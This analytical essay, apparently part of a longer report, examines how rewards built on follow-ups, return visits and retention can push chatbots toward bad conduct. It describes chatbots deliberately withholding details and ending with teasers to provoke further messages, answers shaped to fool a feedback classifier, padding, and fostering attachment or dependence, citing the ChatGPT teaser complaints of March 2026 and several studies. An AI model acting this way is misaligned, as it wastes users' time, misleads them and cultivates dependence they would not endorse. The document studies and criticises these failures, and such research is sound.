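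| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Sign of the feedback only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

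Using the content of complaints gave the best scores on short questions but poor scores on long ones. The LMSYS data gave similar results, except that Mistral's MT-Bench score was slightly lower with complaints than with random requests. Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from copying a stronger model, which worked without any feedback. Using only whether the feedback was positive or negative lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both datasets.

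Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the instructions less closely. Another of their tests supports this. A reward model compared WildChat answers written with the user's complaint in view against answers written from scratch. The complaint-based answers won 9% of the time when judged against the original request alone, and still only 44% when the reward model also considered the complaint.

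One user's next question is a poor guide to what other users wanted from the first answer. If a user asks for a vegetarian version of a stew, that doesn't mean the chatbot should add one to every recipe.

Training on praise would also reward some of the answers a company most wants to prevent. In both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users thanking the chatbot for not refusing improper requests. Some LMSYS users praised it to encourage it to go further.

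Refusals explain few of the complaints, though. They made up less than 3% of answers in either dataset and were about as common before praise as before complaints. They still matter, because Peng and colleagues traced considerable harm to a few mislabelled refusals.

### How the sign of the reward shapes the answer

Suppose 100 users ask for the stew recipe and get a complete answer. Another 100 get a truncated answer that leaves out the cooking time and ends by mentioning a trick to make the stew keep longer. A third group gets an overlong answer, with the recipe buried among variations, nutrition tables and the history of stew. All the numbers are invented.

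| Answer | Repair | Clarification | Next step | Thanks | Provoked curiosity | All follow-ups | Users who cook a good stew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 85 |
| Truncated | 5 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 22 | 70 | 75 |
| Overlong | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 70 |

If the company gives +1 for any follow-up, the truncated answer scores highest, with 70 points. Most of those points come from users who had to ask for the cooking time or the trick. Leaving things out on purpose so that users have to ask again is called artificial incompleteness. Under a reward for follow-ups, it earns points both when users ask for the missing information and when they ask about the hint.

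The scoring method in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, described earlier, comes close to this reward. It counts "continue" in the next message as a good sign, which it can be, but people also type it when an answer stops halfway. In one message that Liu and colleagues labelled, the user praised the answer and, in the same sentence, asked the chatbot to continue from step 17.

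If the company instead gives −1 for any follow-up, the overlong answer scores highest, at −12, although it produces the fewest good stews. It answers questions that hardly anyone would have asked, and some users skimmed past the cooking time and never realised they had missed it.

This penalty favours length because it ignores the time people spend reading. Suppose a paragraph of 80 words prevents a question that one user in 100 would ask. It improves the average reward by 0.01, so training favours adding it. If each user takes 20 seconds to read it, 100 users together spend over half an hour to save one of them a short message. The company could subtract a small amount λ for each word. A paragraph of n words that prevents a follow-up with probability p then raises the reward only if

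p > λn

With a per-word penalty of λ = 0.001, adding an 80-word paragraph raises the reward only if it prevents a follow-up from more than 8% of users. This limits padding, but the company has to choose λ, and recipes and legal questions need different values.

A chatbot can also prevent follow-ups by closing the conversation too early. "That's everything you need, enjoy your stew!" may discourage a user who still has a question from asking it, or convince her that she doesn't need to. The penalty also discourages clarifying questions. A chatbot should ask about allergies before recommending a stew thickened with peanut butter, but it loses a point when the user replies, which encourages it to guess instead.

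No company appears to have described training a general-purpose chatbot to avoid all follow-ups, so the link between such training and wordiness is an inference. When Cursor evaluates Composer, it counts only follow-ups that express dissatisfaction, so thanks and new tasks aren't penalised.

Rewarding follow-ups by their content seems to solve the problem. Suppose a next step or thanks earns +1, and a repair, clarification or provoked question earns −1. The complete answer then scores 15 + 5 − 4 − 6 = 10, the overlong one 2 and the truncated one −44, so the complete answer correctly ranks first.

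But a classifier has to sort the follow-ups, and training will push the model towards answers whose follow-ups the classifier gets wrong. A fourth answer might give the full recipe, including the cooking time, and hold back only the trick. It would get the same follow-ups as the complete answer, plus 22 from curious users. If the classifier labels all 22 as provoked, the answer scores −12. If it labels more than half of them as natural next steps, the answer scores higher than the complete one.

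If a chatbot hints at a trick without explaining it, the user may reply, "Sure, what's the trick?" This sounds eager, so a classifier that receives only the user's message can hardly avoid counting it as a sign of a good answer. To get this right, the classifier would also need the previous answer, and would have to detect the hint and assess whether the missing information belonged there. The chatbot could also prompt users to thank it by ending every answer with a request to say whether it helped.

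Not every omission is artificial incompleteness, since a good answer has to stop somewhere. A rough test is to compare the time it costs users to read an extra detail with the time it costs to ask for it. Suppose the detail takes t seconds to read, asking for it takes c seconds including the wait, and a share p of users want it. Including it costs everyone t seconds, while leaving it out costs the interested users c + t seconds each. Including it saves time overall if

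p > t / (c + t)

With c = 20, a trick that takes 4 seconds to read belongs in the answer if more than 17% of users want it. A one-minute explanation of how to thicken sauces should wait for a follow-up unless more than 75% do. The test doesn't count users who would have benefited from the detail but didn't know to ask, so it leads to somewhat too many omissions.

### When worse search results increased usage

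Search engines had the same problem before chatbots did. Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft describe the best-known case in a 2012 paper, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. During an A/B test on Bing, a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were so bad.

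Both numbers were important measures of success at Bing, so a team that judged releases by them alone would have had good reason to ship the bug. The bug raised them by accidentally making results worse, and a training process would have many more chances to find ways of doing the same.

Kohavi and colleagues explain what went wrong by splitting the total into three parts:

queries per month = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

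In an A/B test, the company sets the number of users in each group, so the change can affect only the other two parts, sessions per user and queries per session. More sessions per user is usually a good sign, because people return to a search engine that works, but more queries per session is often a bad sign, because people who find what they need don't have to search again.

Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 3 queries in each, or 30 queries in total. A bug that raises queries per session to 3.5 and lowers sessions to 9.6 produces 33.6 queries. The total rises by 12% even though the user has started to go elsewhere.

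Kohavi and colleagues want queries per session to fall only if people still complete what they came to do, because users who give up also stop searching.

The same split works for chatbots, with messages in place of queries. Follow-ups increase messages per session, so total messages per month can hold steady or rise while the number of sessions falls. For recipes, letters and other practical requests, a company should worry about a rise in total messages until it knows whether sessions or messages per session have risen.

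### ChatGPT's teaser endings in March 2026

In March 2026, ChatGPT users began to complain about answers that ended like clickbait. One user had asked for a chicken stew recipe and how long the stew would keep in the fridge. According to the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, ChatGPT answered in detail, then offered a trick that cooks use to make stew last a day longer. When he accepted, it offered another little-known tip for making the stew much tastier. He posted about it on Reddit, where hundreds of people voted or commented.

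The first offer is close to a pure case of artificial incompleteness. The user had asked how long the stew would keep, and the trick addressed that question and would probably have fit in one sentence.

Other endings are harder to judge. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes an answer about heart valve replacement that gave the writer all he needed. ChatGPT then offered to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are and "What famous people have had valve surgery (there are quite a few)." The offers about risk and survival could help a worried patient, and it was reasonable to leave those details out of the first answer. The offer about famous people is closer to a teaser, because it was unrelated to his question and the parenthesis served only to make him curious.

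The French version, TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse*, describes how easily a reader could spend half an hour on the heart valves of Arnold Schwarzenegger and Mick Jagger. ChatGPT's suggestion worked on the writer, at least for a moment. He told ChatGPT not to suggest related topics, using its custom instructions, where users describe how they want it to behave. The suggestions at the end of its answers became less frequent but didn't disappear.

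The complaints followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised better conversational flow and fewer "unnecessary dead ends". TechRadar's writer noticed the endings in both this model and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

ChatGPT had already annoyed people by ending answers with offers phrased as questions. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that they stopped only after the writer told ChatGPT never to end a response with a question. On 11 March 2026, PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* reported that questions such as "Would you like to know more…?" had stopped. That is compatible with the complaints about teasers, because "If you want, I can also explain…" isn't a question. A company that counted question marks at the end of answers would therefore have recorded an improvement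 even if the teasers continued.

According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*, OpenAI then said in its release notes that an update would improve the tone of follow-ups and end fewer answers with teaser phrases such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe". TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* dates the update to mid-March, so it came within about two weeks of the launch.

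The notes, as these outlets quote them, are about wording. A chatbot could stop using every phrase on the list and still withhold the trick about the stew. It could also keep "if you want" and make an honest offer. Such phrases are easy to count, but a drop in the count wouldn't show that the answers had become more complete.

Večernji list calls the teasers a deliberate feature. It says they appeared at about the same time as a trial of advertising in ChatGPT, so many people concluded that OpenAI wanted longer sessions to attract advertisers. It also reports that OpenAI changed its privacy policy so that "engagement signals", including replies to teasers, can help personalise the advertisements that free users see. If that is accurate, replies have commercial value, but using them to choose advertisements is separate from using them to train the model.

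None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3 Instant to increase its follow-up rate, and the company doesn't appear to have published what it rewarded. Follow-ups could have influenced which version OpenAI released, since its pre-launch tests have included usage patterns. But the same teasers could also have come from raters who liked offers of further help, from OpenAI's instructions, or from an excessive attempt to remove dead ends.

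The episode weakens one reason for pessimism about teasers. In the farewell experiment, people who read a cliffhanger were no more likely to say they would leave the app. But ChatGPT's users complained loudly, and some said on Reddit that they had stopped using it. The pattern was obvious to them because they saw teasers at the end of answer after answer. They might never have complained about a chatbot that used one once a week.

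### Testing chatbots for engagement hooks

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models for behaviour that encourages attachment, dependence or needlessly long conversations. One of the nine behaviours it measured is the engagement hook, which it defines as any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for.

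The researchers used a series of language models to search people's ChatGPT conversations in WildChat for casual ones in which ChatGPT's reply broke one of the rules. That left 322 real opening messages, and the researchers added 647 rewritten ones, which seven people couldn't tell from real messages.

Three older models then answered every message. If any of them broke a rule, the message became a test for that rule. This produced 3,147 checks, about 16% of them for engagement hooks. In the main test, each of the 26 models answered each message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the answer broke the rule. Because the test used only messages known to provoke such behaviour, hooks should be less common in ordinary use.

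Claude Opus 4.6 flagged engagement hooks in 49.3% of the answers it checked for them. The best and worst models differed by more than 50 percentage points, so hooks are avoidable. Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate. It also broke the fewest rules overall, at 13.8% of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason before answering reduced its rate of hooks only from 36.3% to 34.1%.

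Both leading models came out after the researchers had published the opening messages, so their developers could have trained on those messages. Huang and colleagues checked this with 229 longer, private conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one wasn't. Hooks were the most common problem the search had found in these conversations, with 126 of 273 confirmed violations. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest overall rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%, so they hadn't merely memorised the public messages.

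The measured rate of hooks depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3% of the same answers. People found the rule easier to apply, and pairs of annotators agreed on 19 of 20 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the annotators 82.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, with a kappa of 0.18. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order across all nine behaviours, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

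When the researchers rephrased a message without changing its meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour. Some of those changes could be due to chance, since the models choose their words partly at random and might have answered the original message differently a second time. Still, using such a judge's verdicts as a reward would make the reward noisy.

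The benchmark also covers only part of the problem that ChatGPT's users complained about. Its filters keep casual conversation and discard requests for information, so they would exclude most questions about recipes or heart valves. The researchers sent messages to the models directly, without the instructions that a company adds in its own app. The definition of a hook is so broad that "Feel free to reach out anytime" counts as much as deliberately withholding information, so a model can improve its score by dropping friendly goodbyes while still holding information back.

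A silent omission is even harder to catch. The judge can recognise when an answer mentions a trick without explaining it, but a recipe that lacks a cooking time contains no such teaser. A more direct test would be to accept every offer the chatbot makes and, when it makes none, to ask the most likely follow-up question. If the reply is regularly a single sentence that most users would have wanted, it belonged in the first answer.

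## Return visits, habit and dependence

A teasing line or an omitted detail is unlikely to produce a return visit, because by then the user has had time to test the answer. If a chatbot leaves the cooking time out of a recipe, the user may send another message that night to ask for it. She is unlikely to come back the next week because of the omission, since she has already made the dish and can use a cookbook if the chatbot wasted her time.

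Earlier evidence partly supports this. At Chai, training on retry labels hardly lengthened conversations but raised 30-day retention more than training on continuation labels did. At Bing, Kohavi and colleagues trusted sessions per user more than queries per session.

The delay before a return visit makes it a better measure of quality only if the user learns in the meantime how good the answer was. A cook who asked for a recipe finds out by eating the dish. A tenant who was told the wrong repair deadline finds out only if her landlord or a court corrects her. Someone who asks why the Roman Republic fell may never learn that the explanation was wrong, and may return the next day because he found it interesting.

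### How OpenAI treats returning

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, and takes a return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI adds that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and that an agent can help someone who isn't in the app, for example by booking a doctor's appointment.

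This is a sensible way to treat conversation length, but the company's reading of return visits assumes that people come back because the product is useful. The three time frames also measure different things, and the shorter the time frame, the more the figure depends on routine. Suppose one user asks for a horoscope every morning and another gets help with her tax return every quarter. A daily count gives the first user about 90 visits for each visit by the second, although the tax help may be worth more than all the horoscopes together. OpenAI doesn't say how it weighs the three, or whether it uses any of them to train models or only to monitor the product.

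The statement also gives a commercial reason to trust the company's aims, which is that people who find ChatGPT helpful will want it to do more and will subscribe for the long term. A flat subscription does remove one incentive to draw out conversations, since a subscriber pays the same whether she gets her answer in one message or ten. But the company still has an incentive to make people attached, because attached users renew too. The argument is weaker still for a free version with advertisements, because each visit is another chance to show one.

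OpenAI doesn't seem to regard return visits as sufficient evidence of usefulness. After withdrawing an update that was too agreeable, it said it was improving how it measures real-world usefulness over the long term. Users who are delusional or emotionally dependent may come back every day, and OpenAI admitted that its 4o model had, in rare cases, failed to recognise signs of these conditions.

### Why people come back

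The same visit in the log can have very different causes.

| Cause | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new need, and trust | The letter got the boiler repaired, so the tenant asks about her deposit | A new subject, at irregular intervals |
| An unfinished task | The landlord ignored the letter | The same subject, within days |
| Habit | A commuter opens the app whenever he sits down on the train | The same time each day, often with no particular request |
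| Attachment | A user misses the character she talks to | Distress when the app is unavailable |
| Stored memories | The chatbot knows three years of medical history | Fewer returns once users can take the history elsewhere |
| A notification | The app sends "How did the interview go?" | A visit within minutes of the message |

Only the first is clearly a good sign about the previous answer. An unfinished task can also be a good sign, since a person writing a thesis has to come back many times however well the chatbot helps. Some people wouldn't object to their habit if someone pointed it out. Dependence means use that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection, and logs don't record whether they would.

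When a user doesn't return, the reason is just as hard to interpret. The tenant may have no legal question for another year. Day-30 retention then counts her as a lost user, even if the chatbot saved her from eviction, and counts the commuter as a success.

Stored memories are a more complicated case because they do make answers better. They also make leaving more expensive. Suppose a user gets benefit A from her present chatbot and would get benefit B from a rival, and that moving her history would cost her c in time and trouble. She stays as long as

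A + c > B

The chatbot she uses now can therefore become worse than its rival by almost c before she leaves, and retention would hardly change during the decline. A company could estimate c by offering a random group of users an easy way to export their history, then comparing their return rate with that of other users.

### Users who stay longer than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a formal reason to prefer return visits to conversation length, though its subject is social media. It begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest might be hoping that somebody will take it away.

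The model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the latest item. System 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to visit at all.

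Four quantities determine what happens. For a chatbot, an item would be one answer.

- v is the average value of an answer to system 2, while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each answer, that system 2 still has something to gain from another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span.
- p is the probability that an answer appeals to system 1, which they call moreishness.

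The user first collects v − W per answer for as long as system 2 is interested, which is 1/(1 − q) answers on average. After that she may be stuck. System 1 keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) answers on average, and each costs her W and gives her nothing. So the expected length of a visit is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and her expected net benefit is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she doesn't visit. The following numbers are invented, with W = 1.

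| Version of the chatbot | v | q | p | Answers per visit (T) | Net benefit per visit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Has more to offer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Spreads the same help over more answers | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Is harder to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Is harder still to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Visits to all three versions last five answers, so the company can't tell them apart by length, even though one is worth ten times as much to the user as the other two. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that produces the longest visits isn't the most beneficial, it is either more moreish than the most beneficial content or has a longer span and a lower value. Artificial incompleteness is an example of the second case, and it works even without a lapse in the user's self-control.

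The last row shows a user who quits. As p rises from 0 to 0.8, her visits lengthen from two answers to six and her benefit falls from 4 to 0. Just above 0.8, she stops visiting. In this version of the model, where the company can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves her with zero benefit. A company that tracked only visit length would see it rise steadily, then lose its keenest user without warning.

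The share of people who visit would reveal the damage if people have different alternatives. Suppose W varies evenly between 0 and 3 across the population, with v = 3 and q = 0.5. When p is 0, everyone visits and gets two answers. When p is 0.75, a visit lasts five answers, but only the 40% of people with a W of 1.2 or less still come. Total usage would also conceal the damage, because both cases produce 200 answers for every 100 people.

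In this example, the people who stay are those with the least to do elsewhere. If the same is true of companion apps, people with full lives would leave first as the apps became more moreish, and the loyal users the company studies next would be increasingly isolated.

A break can also separate the cases. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that suggesting one gives system 2 a chance to take over, so if many users leave at that point, the content was probably moreish. In the version that is hard to put down, three of the five answers come after the user has had enough, so if a break came before a randomly chosen answer, there would be a 60% chance that she was ready to leave. In the version that has more to offer, the chance would be zero.

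OpenAI should be able to run this test, because it introduced break reminders during long sessions on the day it published its statement. The pop-up's wording makes the result harder to interpret, though, because the only buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither fits a user who wants to stop but wasn't helped.

The model's argument is stronger because it doesn't rely on greed. The company wants only its users' welfare, but still goes wrong by treating behaviour as preference. The argument for return visits assumes instead that system 2 makes every decision to visit and correctly predicts its average gain, so a return is always evidence of benefit. But people also open apps without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness leaves out some features of addiction, in which past use changes how much a person gains or suffers later, and that they haven't modelled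 habits that form over time.

### Inferring benefit from the timing of visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta relax that assumption in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024) by allowing impulse to cause return visits too. They propose that impulse and benefit bring people back at different speeds, so a company could separate the two by looking at when users return.

They use a Hawkes process, a kind of point process in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. Here the events are visits. At time t, a user's rate of returning is

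λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)) ]

where the sum runs over all her earlier visits, each at some time t′. The base rate μ covers visits that no earlier visit prompted. The first term in the brackets is the impulsive pull of an earlier visit, and the second is the pull of the benefit she got from it. Each α is the average number of further visits that a visit directly triggers in that way, and each β sets how fast the pull fades. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, so impulse fades faster.

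Suppose two visits each trigger 0.4 further visits on average, one purely through impulse and the other purely through benefit. With the decay rates from the paper's simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day, the impulsive visit at first triggers returns at four times the rate of the beneficial one. The two rates are equal after about 11 hours. After a full day the beneficial visit's rate is five times that of the impulsive one, and after two days it is a hundred times. A company that counted returns over a week would find almost no difference between the two visits, because they differ only in when the returns happen.

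The values of α depend on what happened during the visit. If x is a list of numbers that describes the content of a visit, the simulations use

α₁ = (1 + x·u₁)/4 and α₂ = (1 + x·u₂)/4

where u₁ lists the features that tempt this user and u₂ the features that benefit her. Once the company has estimated both lists, it can ignore u₁ and choose content by u₂ alone.

It estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the values that make the observed visits most probable. For visits at times t₁, t₂ and so on over a period of length D, the quantity to maximize is

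log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt, with the integral running from 0 to D

The first part rises when the model gives a high rate at the times the user visited. The second part subtracts more when the rate is high at any point in the period, including the hours when she didn't visit.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data this method recovers the true values if several conditions hold. The two decay rates must differ, and the content must vary enough for every feature to show its effect. There must also be at least one stretch of time in which the user would have seen the same content whenever she arrived. Finally, the content of a visit must not depend on when the earlier visits took place, a condition they call crucial.

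Their experiments used simulated users who follow the equations exactly. When impulse and benefit pointed in even slightly different directions, choosing content for general engagement achieved only about half the possible benefit, while choosing it by the estimated u₂ achieved nearly all of it. When the two decay rates were equal, the errors in u₁ and u₂ became very large because timing no longer distinguished them.

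These results show that the method works if the model is correct, but nobody has tested it on real people. One simulation used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each to learn about a single user. Someone who opened a chatbot five times a day would take about 560 years to make that many visits. The paper suggests pooling data from similar users, but a company would then need to know which users are similar.

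### Where attachment breaks the model

The method identifies a benefit by how slowly it fades, but attachment to a chatbot also fades slowly. A user who misses her companion may feel drawn back for weeks. The method would attribute her returns to u₂, the list of beneficial features, and the company would then select whatever made her attached, believing it had removed temptation from the target. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, in which a person's visits may have little to do with her experience of earlier ones.

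Habit causes a different error. If the commuter opens the app on every train journey whatever happened the day before, his visits belong in the base rate μ. The visits of a satisfied user who has come to trust the chatbot and uses it whenever a need arises also belong there, so a high μ could reflect either habit or trust.

The equation also can't represent an answer that makes the next visit unnecessary. Both values of α are zero or more, so every visit either raises the rate of return or leaves it unchanged. That is reasonable for videos, since watching a good one rarely makes a person less interested in watching another. But the best possible answer for the tenant is a letter that gets her boiler repaired, which removes her reason to come back. A model fitted to her visits would tend to give that answer a low α₂, and a higher one to advice that took three more visits to correct.

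Chatbots can also easily violate the condition on content, and the proof doesn't cover cases where they do. A companion chatbot that greets a user after four days with "I was starting to worry about you" is changing its content because the user was away. Even an ordinary assistant that remembers earlier conversations will say different things depending on how recently the user last visited and what they told it.

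Agarwal and colleagues argue that the approach is better than measures of engagement even if it is only roughly right, and they cite evidence that benefit and long-term retention are positively correlated. That may be enough for a feed of news and videos. With companion apps, the slow component may not reflect benefit, so a company would need other evidence, such as what users say about their own use, before interpreting it that way.

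### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

The largest experiment on dependence described here is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of conversation. People used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They talked about anything they liked, about a set personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or about a set impersonal one such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

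Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences. Neither measure covers loss of skill, such as when a programmer can no longer write a simple function alone.

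People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with others, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These associations held after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores. The regression coefficient was largest for dependence, at 0.10, compared with 0.04 for problematic use, 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising.

But the researchers assigned only the kind of chatbot and conversation, and people chose how long to talk. People who are becoming lonelier for some other reason may talk to a chatbot more. Adjusting for the first questionnaire deals with part of this. It works less well for dependence, because the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the adjustment removes any attachment that had formed by then. Fang and colleagues also point to research on video games in which intense players were better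 off than lonely people who played casually, so heavy use alone doesn't establish harm.

The randomized part of the trial contradicts a simple story in which a more appealing chatbot creates more dependence.

| Way of talking | Minutes per day | Dependence compared with text, at equal use |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.11 |

People talked longest to the engaging voice but, when the comparison was adjusted for minutes of use, were less dependent on it than people who typed. This comparison doesn't give the total effect of assigning someone to the engaging voice. The voice itself led people to talk longer, so adjusting for minutes removes one way it could have made them dependent. The advantages of voice over text also shrank among heavy users, and with the neutral voice, long daily use went with less socialising and more problematic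 use than it did with text.

Dependence rose more steeply with daily conversation time when topics were impersonal than when conversation was open-ended. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence at average levels of use. A company therefore can't assume that a user who returns every day for facts isn't dependent, or that one who returns to talk about her feelings is.

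In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the month were also more dependent on it, with a coefficient of 0.13. Trust is half of the first cause in the table above, the cause that makes a return visit a good sign. If trust and dependence grow together, returning users who report trust in a survey may still be dependent.

Dependence in this group was modest, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People talked to the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, hardly more than the researchers had asked for, though one person averaged nearly 28 minutes. Across all conditions, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

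The trial can't show whether dependence produces return visits, because everyone was told to return daily. The following month, when nobody had to return, would have been more informative. If the people who scored high on dependence had kept coming back then while wishing they didn't, that would have been direct evidence that retention can rise for a bad reason.

### Why returns are hard to train on and easy to select for

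A month's delay is a serious obstacle to training. Cursor retrains its coding agent about every five hours. A company on that schedule would replace its model about 144 times before it learned whether a new user was still active on day 30, so the label would apply to answers from a model it no longer used.

The second obstacle is that one label covers a month of answers. Suppose a user receives 200 answers and then returns. Some were excellent, some were useless, and one may have nearly made her leave. Policy gradient training would make all 200 more probable, because they share one reward. Good answers appear more often in the histories of people who return, so training does eventually separate them from the bad ones, but this takes an enormous amount of data.

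A short calculation shows how much. To detect a difference δ in the return rate between two groups, at two standard errors, each group needs

n = 8r(1 − r)/δ²

users, where r is the return rate. If 20% of users return, a difference of one percentage point takes 12,800 users per group, and even then the test would miss it about half the time. If that point is the combined effect of 200 answers, each contributes 0.005 points, and detecting the effect of one answer would take over 500 million users per group.

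Companies can predict return visits from users' early behaviour instead of waiting to observe them, but training a model on that prediction then increases the early behaviour. For example, if people who discuss their feelings in the first week are more likely to be active a month later, the model would learn to bring up feelings with everyone.

A company can still use return visits to choose between finished versions of a product. An A/B test can compare them without identifying which answer brought a user back, and the 12,800 users per group needed to detect a one-point difference are few for a popular chatbot. A slightly warmer manner may make no noticeable difference in any one answer but can matter over 200 answers, and the test measures the combined effect.

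Choosing the version with the best retention selects for everything that raises retention, including users' attachment to the chatbot. Suppose a company tests ten candidates for each release, and their effects on retention through usefulness and through attachment vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Picking the best of the ten raises retention by about 1.1 points on average, and half of that comes from attachment. If the company releases a new version every month and each batch of candidates varies as much as the last, attachment adds about 6.5 points of retention in a year. This can happen even if nobody at the company intends it and no training run uses retention as a reward.

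Agarwal and colleagues give a similar warning about maximizing daily active users. A system can raise that number by making every visit so tempting that the impulse to return never has time to fade. The steady visits then look like loyalty, even though they come from a short-lived pull.

The four-week trial gives a small example of what a usage test can miss, though the test here is daily minutes of use, not return visits. By that test, a company would have chosen the engaging voice over the other two ways of talking. But an automated classifier found signs that the chatbot was ignoring the user's boundaries in 14% of that version's messages, compared with 3% in text. Fang and colleagues suggest that this could be partly because voice conversation cuts people off before they have formed their thoughts.

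### Messages that bring users back

The most direct way to raise return visits is to contact people who haven't returned. Yun and colleagues describe chatbots as changing from reactive tools into proactive daily companions. In their diagram of a conversation with Day, the companion from their month-long study, the chatbot speaks first, asking how a meeting went, and the person joins in. They stress that people keep ultimate control over when a chat begins and ends.

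That is true, but a message on a locked phone changes how a person exercises that control. Instead of having to think of the app and decide to open it in order to return, she now has to leave a question unanswered in order to stay away. If the message comes from a character she talks to every night, ignoring it may feel rude, much as leaving did when a companion app answered a goodbye with a complaint.

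In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, such a message bypasses the decision that made return visits informative. They discuss a similar case, in which posts that friends share through other services reach people who never chose to visit the platform. They say that if much of the traffic for some kind of content arrives this way, a platform might conclude that the content is moreish. The same reasoning would apply to an app whose users mostly come back within minutes of a notification.

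Suppose 1,000 people haven't opened a chatbot app for a week, and 100 of them would return in the next few days without a prompt. The app sends everyone a message, and 180 return. Retention in this group has risen from 10% to 18%, even though the chatbot's answers haven't improved. Some of the 80 extra visitors may be glad of the reminder. Others will look at the message, feel briefly guilty and close the app, but their visits will also be logged as returns.

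The messages would also distort any attempt to learn from the timing of visits. If the app messages people three days after their last visit, many will return on the third day. In a Hawkes model that omits the messages, these returns would look like evidence that the benefit of the previous conversation was still strong after three days. Adding a separate term for recent messages would help, but apps tend to message users who seem likely to leave, so the users who got messages would still differ from those who didn't.

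A company can rule out notifications as a cause of return visits by withholding all of them from a randomly chosen group of users and judging new versions of the chatbot only by how often that group returns. Habit, attachment and stored memories can still bring those users back. The company would also lose some visits, which a team with a retention target may be reluctant to accept.

Messages that the user asked for are different. If the tenant tells the chatbot to remind her in 14 days to check whether her landlord has replied, she has already decided that she wants to come back, and a reminder that arrives on time is part of the help. The company can distinguish this reminder from an uninvited message without inferring her state of mind, because her request is in the log.

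## How explicit ratings fare under optimization

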